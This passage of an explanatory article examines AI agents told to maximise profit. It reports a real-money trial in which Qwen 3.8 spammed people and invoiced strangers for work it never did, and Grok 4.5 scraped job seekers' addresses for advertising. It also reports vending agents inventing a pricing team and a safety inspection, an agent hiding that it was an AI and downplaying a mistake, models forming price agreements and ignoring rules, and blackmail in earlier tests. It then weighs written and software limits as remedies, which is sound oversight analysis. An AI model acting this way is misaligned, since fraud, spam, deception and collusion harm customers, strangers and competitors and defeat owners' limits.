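Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs is neutral, since Anthropic benefits from a reassuring figure and Andon Labs gets attention from alarming stories. Anthropic's average is more useful to someone who wants a model to answer questions or write software, but Andon Labs' simulation is closer to the job a shop owner has in mind when planning to tell an agent to make as much money as possible.

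### What happened with real money?

In September 2026 the research group Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and an unlocked computer each, and told them to "make as much money as possible". The models interacted with real people during the 72-hour trial.

Two of the agents behaved badly. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to invoicing strangers through the payment company Stripe for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) puts the total billed at $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from the forum Hacker News and sent them so much advertising that one recipient complained publicly. The seven agents sent 2,797 spam emails in total.

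Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, and none of the agents earned anything. The agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent another $360 on purchases. Most of them chose to sleep for most of the three days, including Muse, which slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

This is the best evidence that the misconduct isn't confined to simulations. Qwen 3.8 may have used the invoices partly as another way to reach people once its email stopped working, but it still billed them for work nobody did. The evidence comes from only one short run per model, and some of the agents may have thought they were in a test. The misconduct was also clumsier than in the vending simulation. Sending thousands of emails takes no understanding of the market, while Opus 5.5 haggled cleverly with an invented price list.

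AI agents running real shops have been dishonest in milder ways. The office vending agents of 2025 invented a pricing team and a safety inspection, mostly because of the same tendency to please people seen in Anthropic's first shop. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, hid from some applicants that it was an AI and played down a mistake that had closed the shop. Hiding its identity served the business, so that example is the most similar to the conduct in the simulation.

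Nobody seems to have reported that an agent in any of the shops invented a supplier quote or formed a cartel. That is only slightly reassuring, because the agents had few opportunities to do either. In Anthropic's first trial, Andon Labs' own staff played the wholesaler, and there was no rival shop's agent to email. The early agents were also weaker negotiators, and were more likely to give customers free items, such as a tungsten cube, than to cheat them out of refunds.

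As of August 2025, Andon Labs could still check nearly every customer conversation by hand, and it looked specifically for deception, power-seeking and scams on customers. An agent that lies to suppliers is harder to catch, because the email looks like normal haggling. A reviewer has to compare the price in the email with what the shop paid to spot the lie.

### Do explicit limits help?

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent what it may not do. Along with the profit goal, an owner could instruct it to obey the law, pay valid refunds, and not discuss prices with competitors or lie to suppliers about other offers.

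Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that a clear rule would help. The model went ahead with one price agreement after finding no rule against it, and turned down another because it thought there probably was one. A clear rule would have settled both cases. It would also remove the excuse that the owner wanted the agent to win at any cost.

But instructions alone aren't enough. When Anthropic told the models in *Agentic Misalignment* not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, they blackmailed less often but didn't stop. Andon Labs' vending agents kept giving discounts after the company told them not to. Fable 5 is an even clearer warning, because the model itself had already stated the rule against price-fixing. A written rule would have been harder to ignore than its own earlier opinion, but it might still have renamed the agreement "market stabilization".

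Some limits can go into the software instead. The email system could block messages to competing shops, which would remove the easiest way to form a cartel. When a machine records a fault, the software could issue refunds below $20 automatically, without the agent deciding. A separate program could check any price in an email to a supplier against the purchase records and hold the email if they don't match, which would have caught the $1.00 soda price.

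Software can't prevent every form of collusion. Even with email blocked, two agents can keep prices up without communicating, by watching each other's machines and never being the first to cut prices. Economists call this tacit collusion, and in the United States it is generally legal unless there is an agreement behind it.

Testing how much a written rule helps would be fairly cheap. Lies to suppliers and refused refunds both occur in the single-player test, so Andon Labs could run a model 23 times with its usual instructions and 23 times with a few added sentences that set limits. That is enough to detect a fall in the share of dishonest runs from 75% to 33%. The 46 runs would cost about $4,800 with GPT-6 Sol or $22,000 with Opus 5.5, at the prices Andon Labs reported in September. Comparing the final balances would also show how much profit an owner gives up by asking for honesty.
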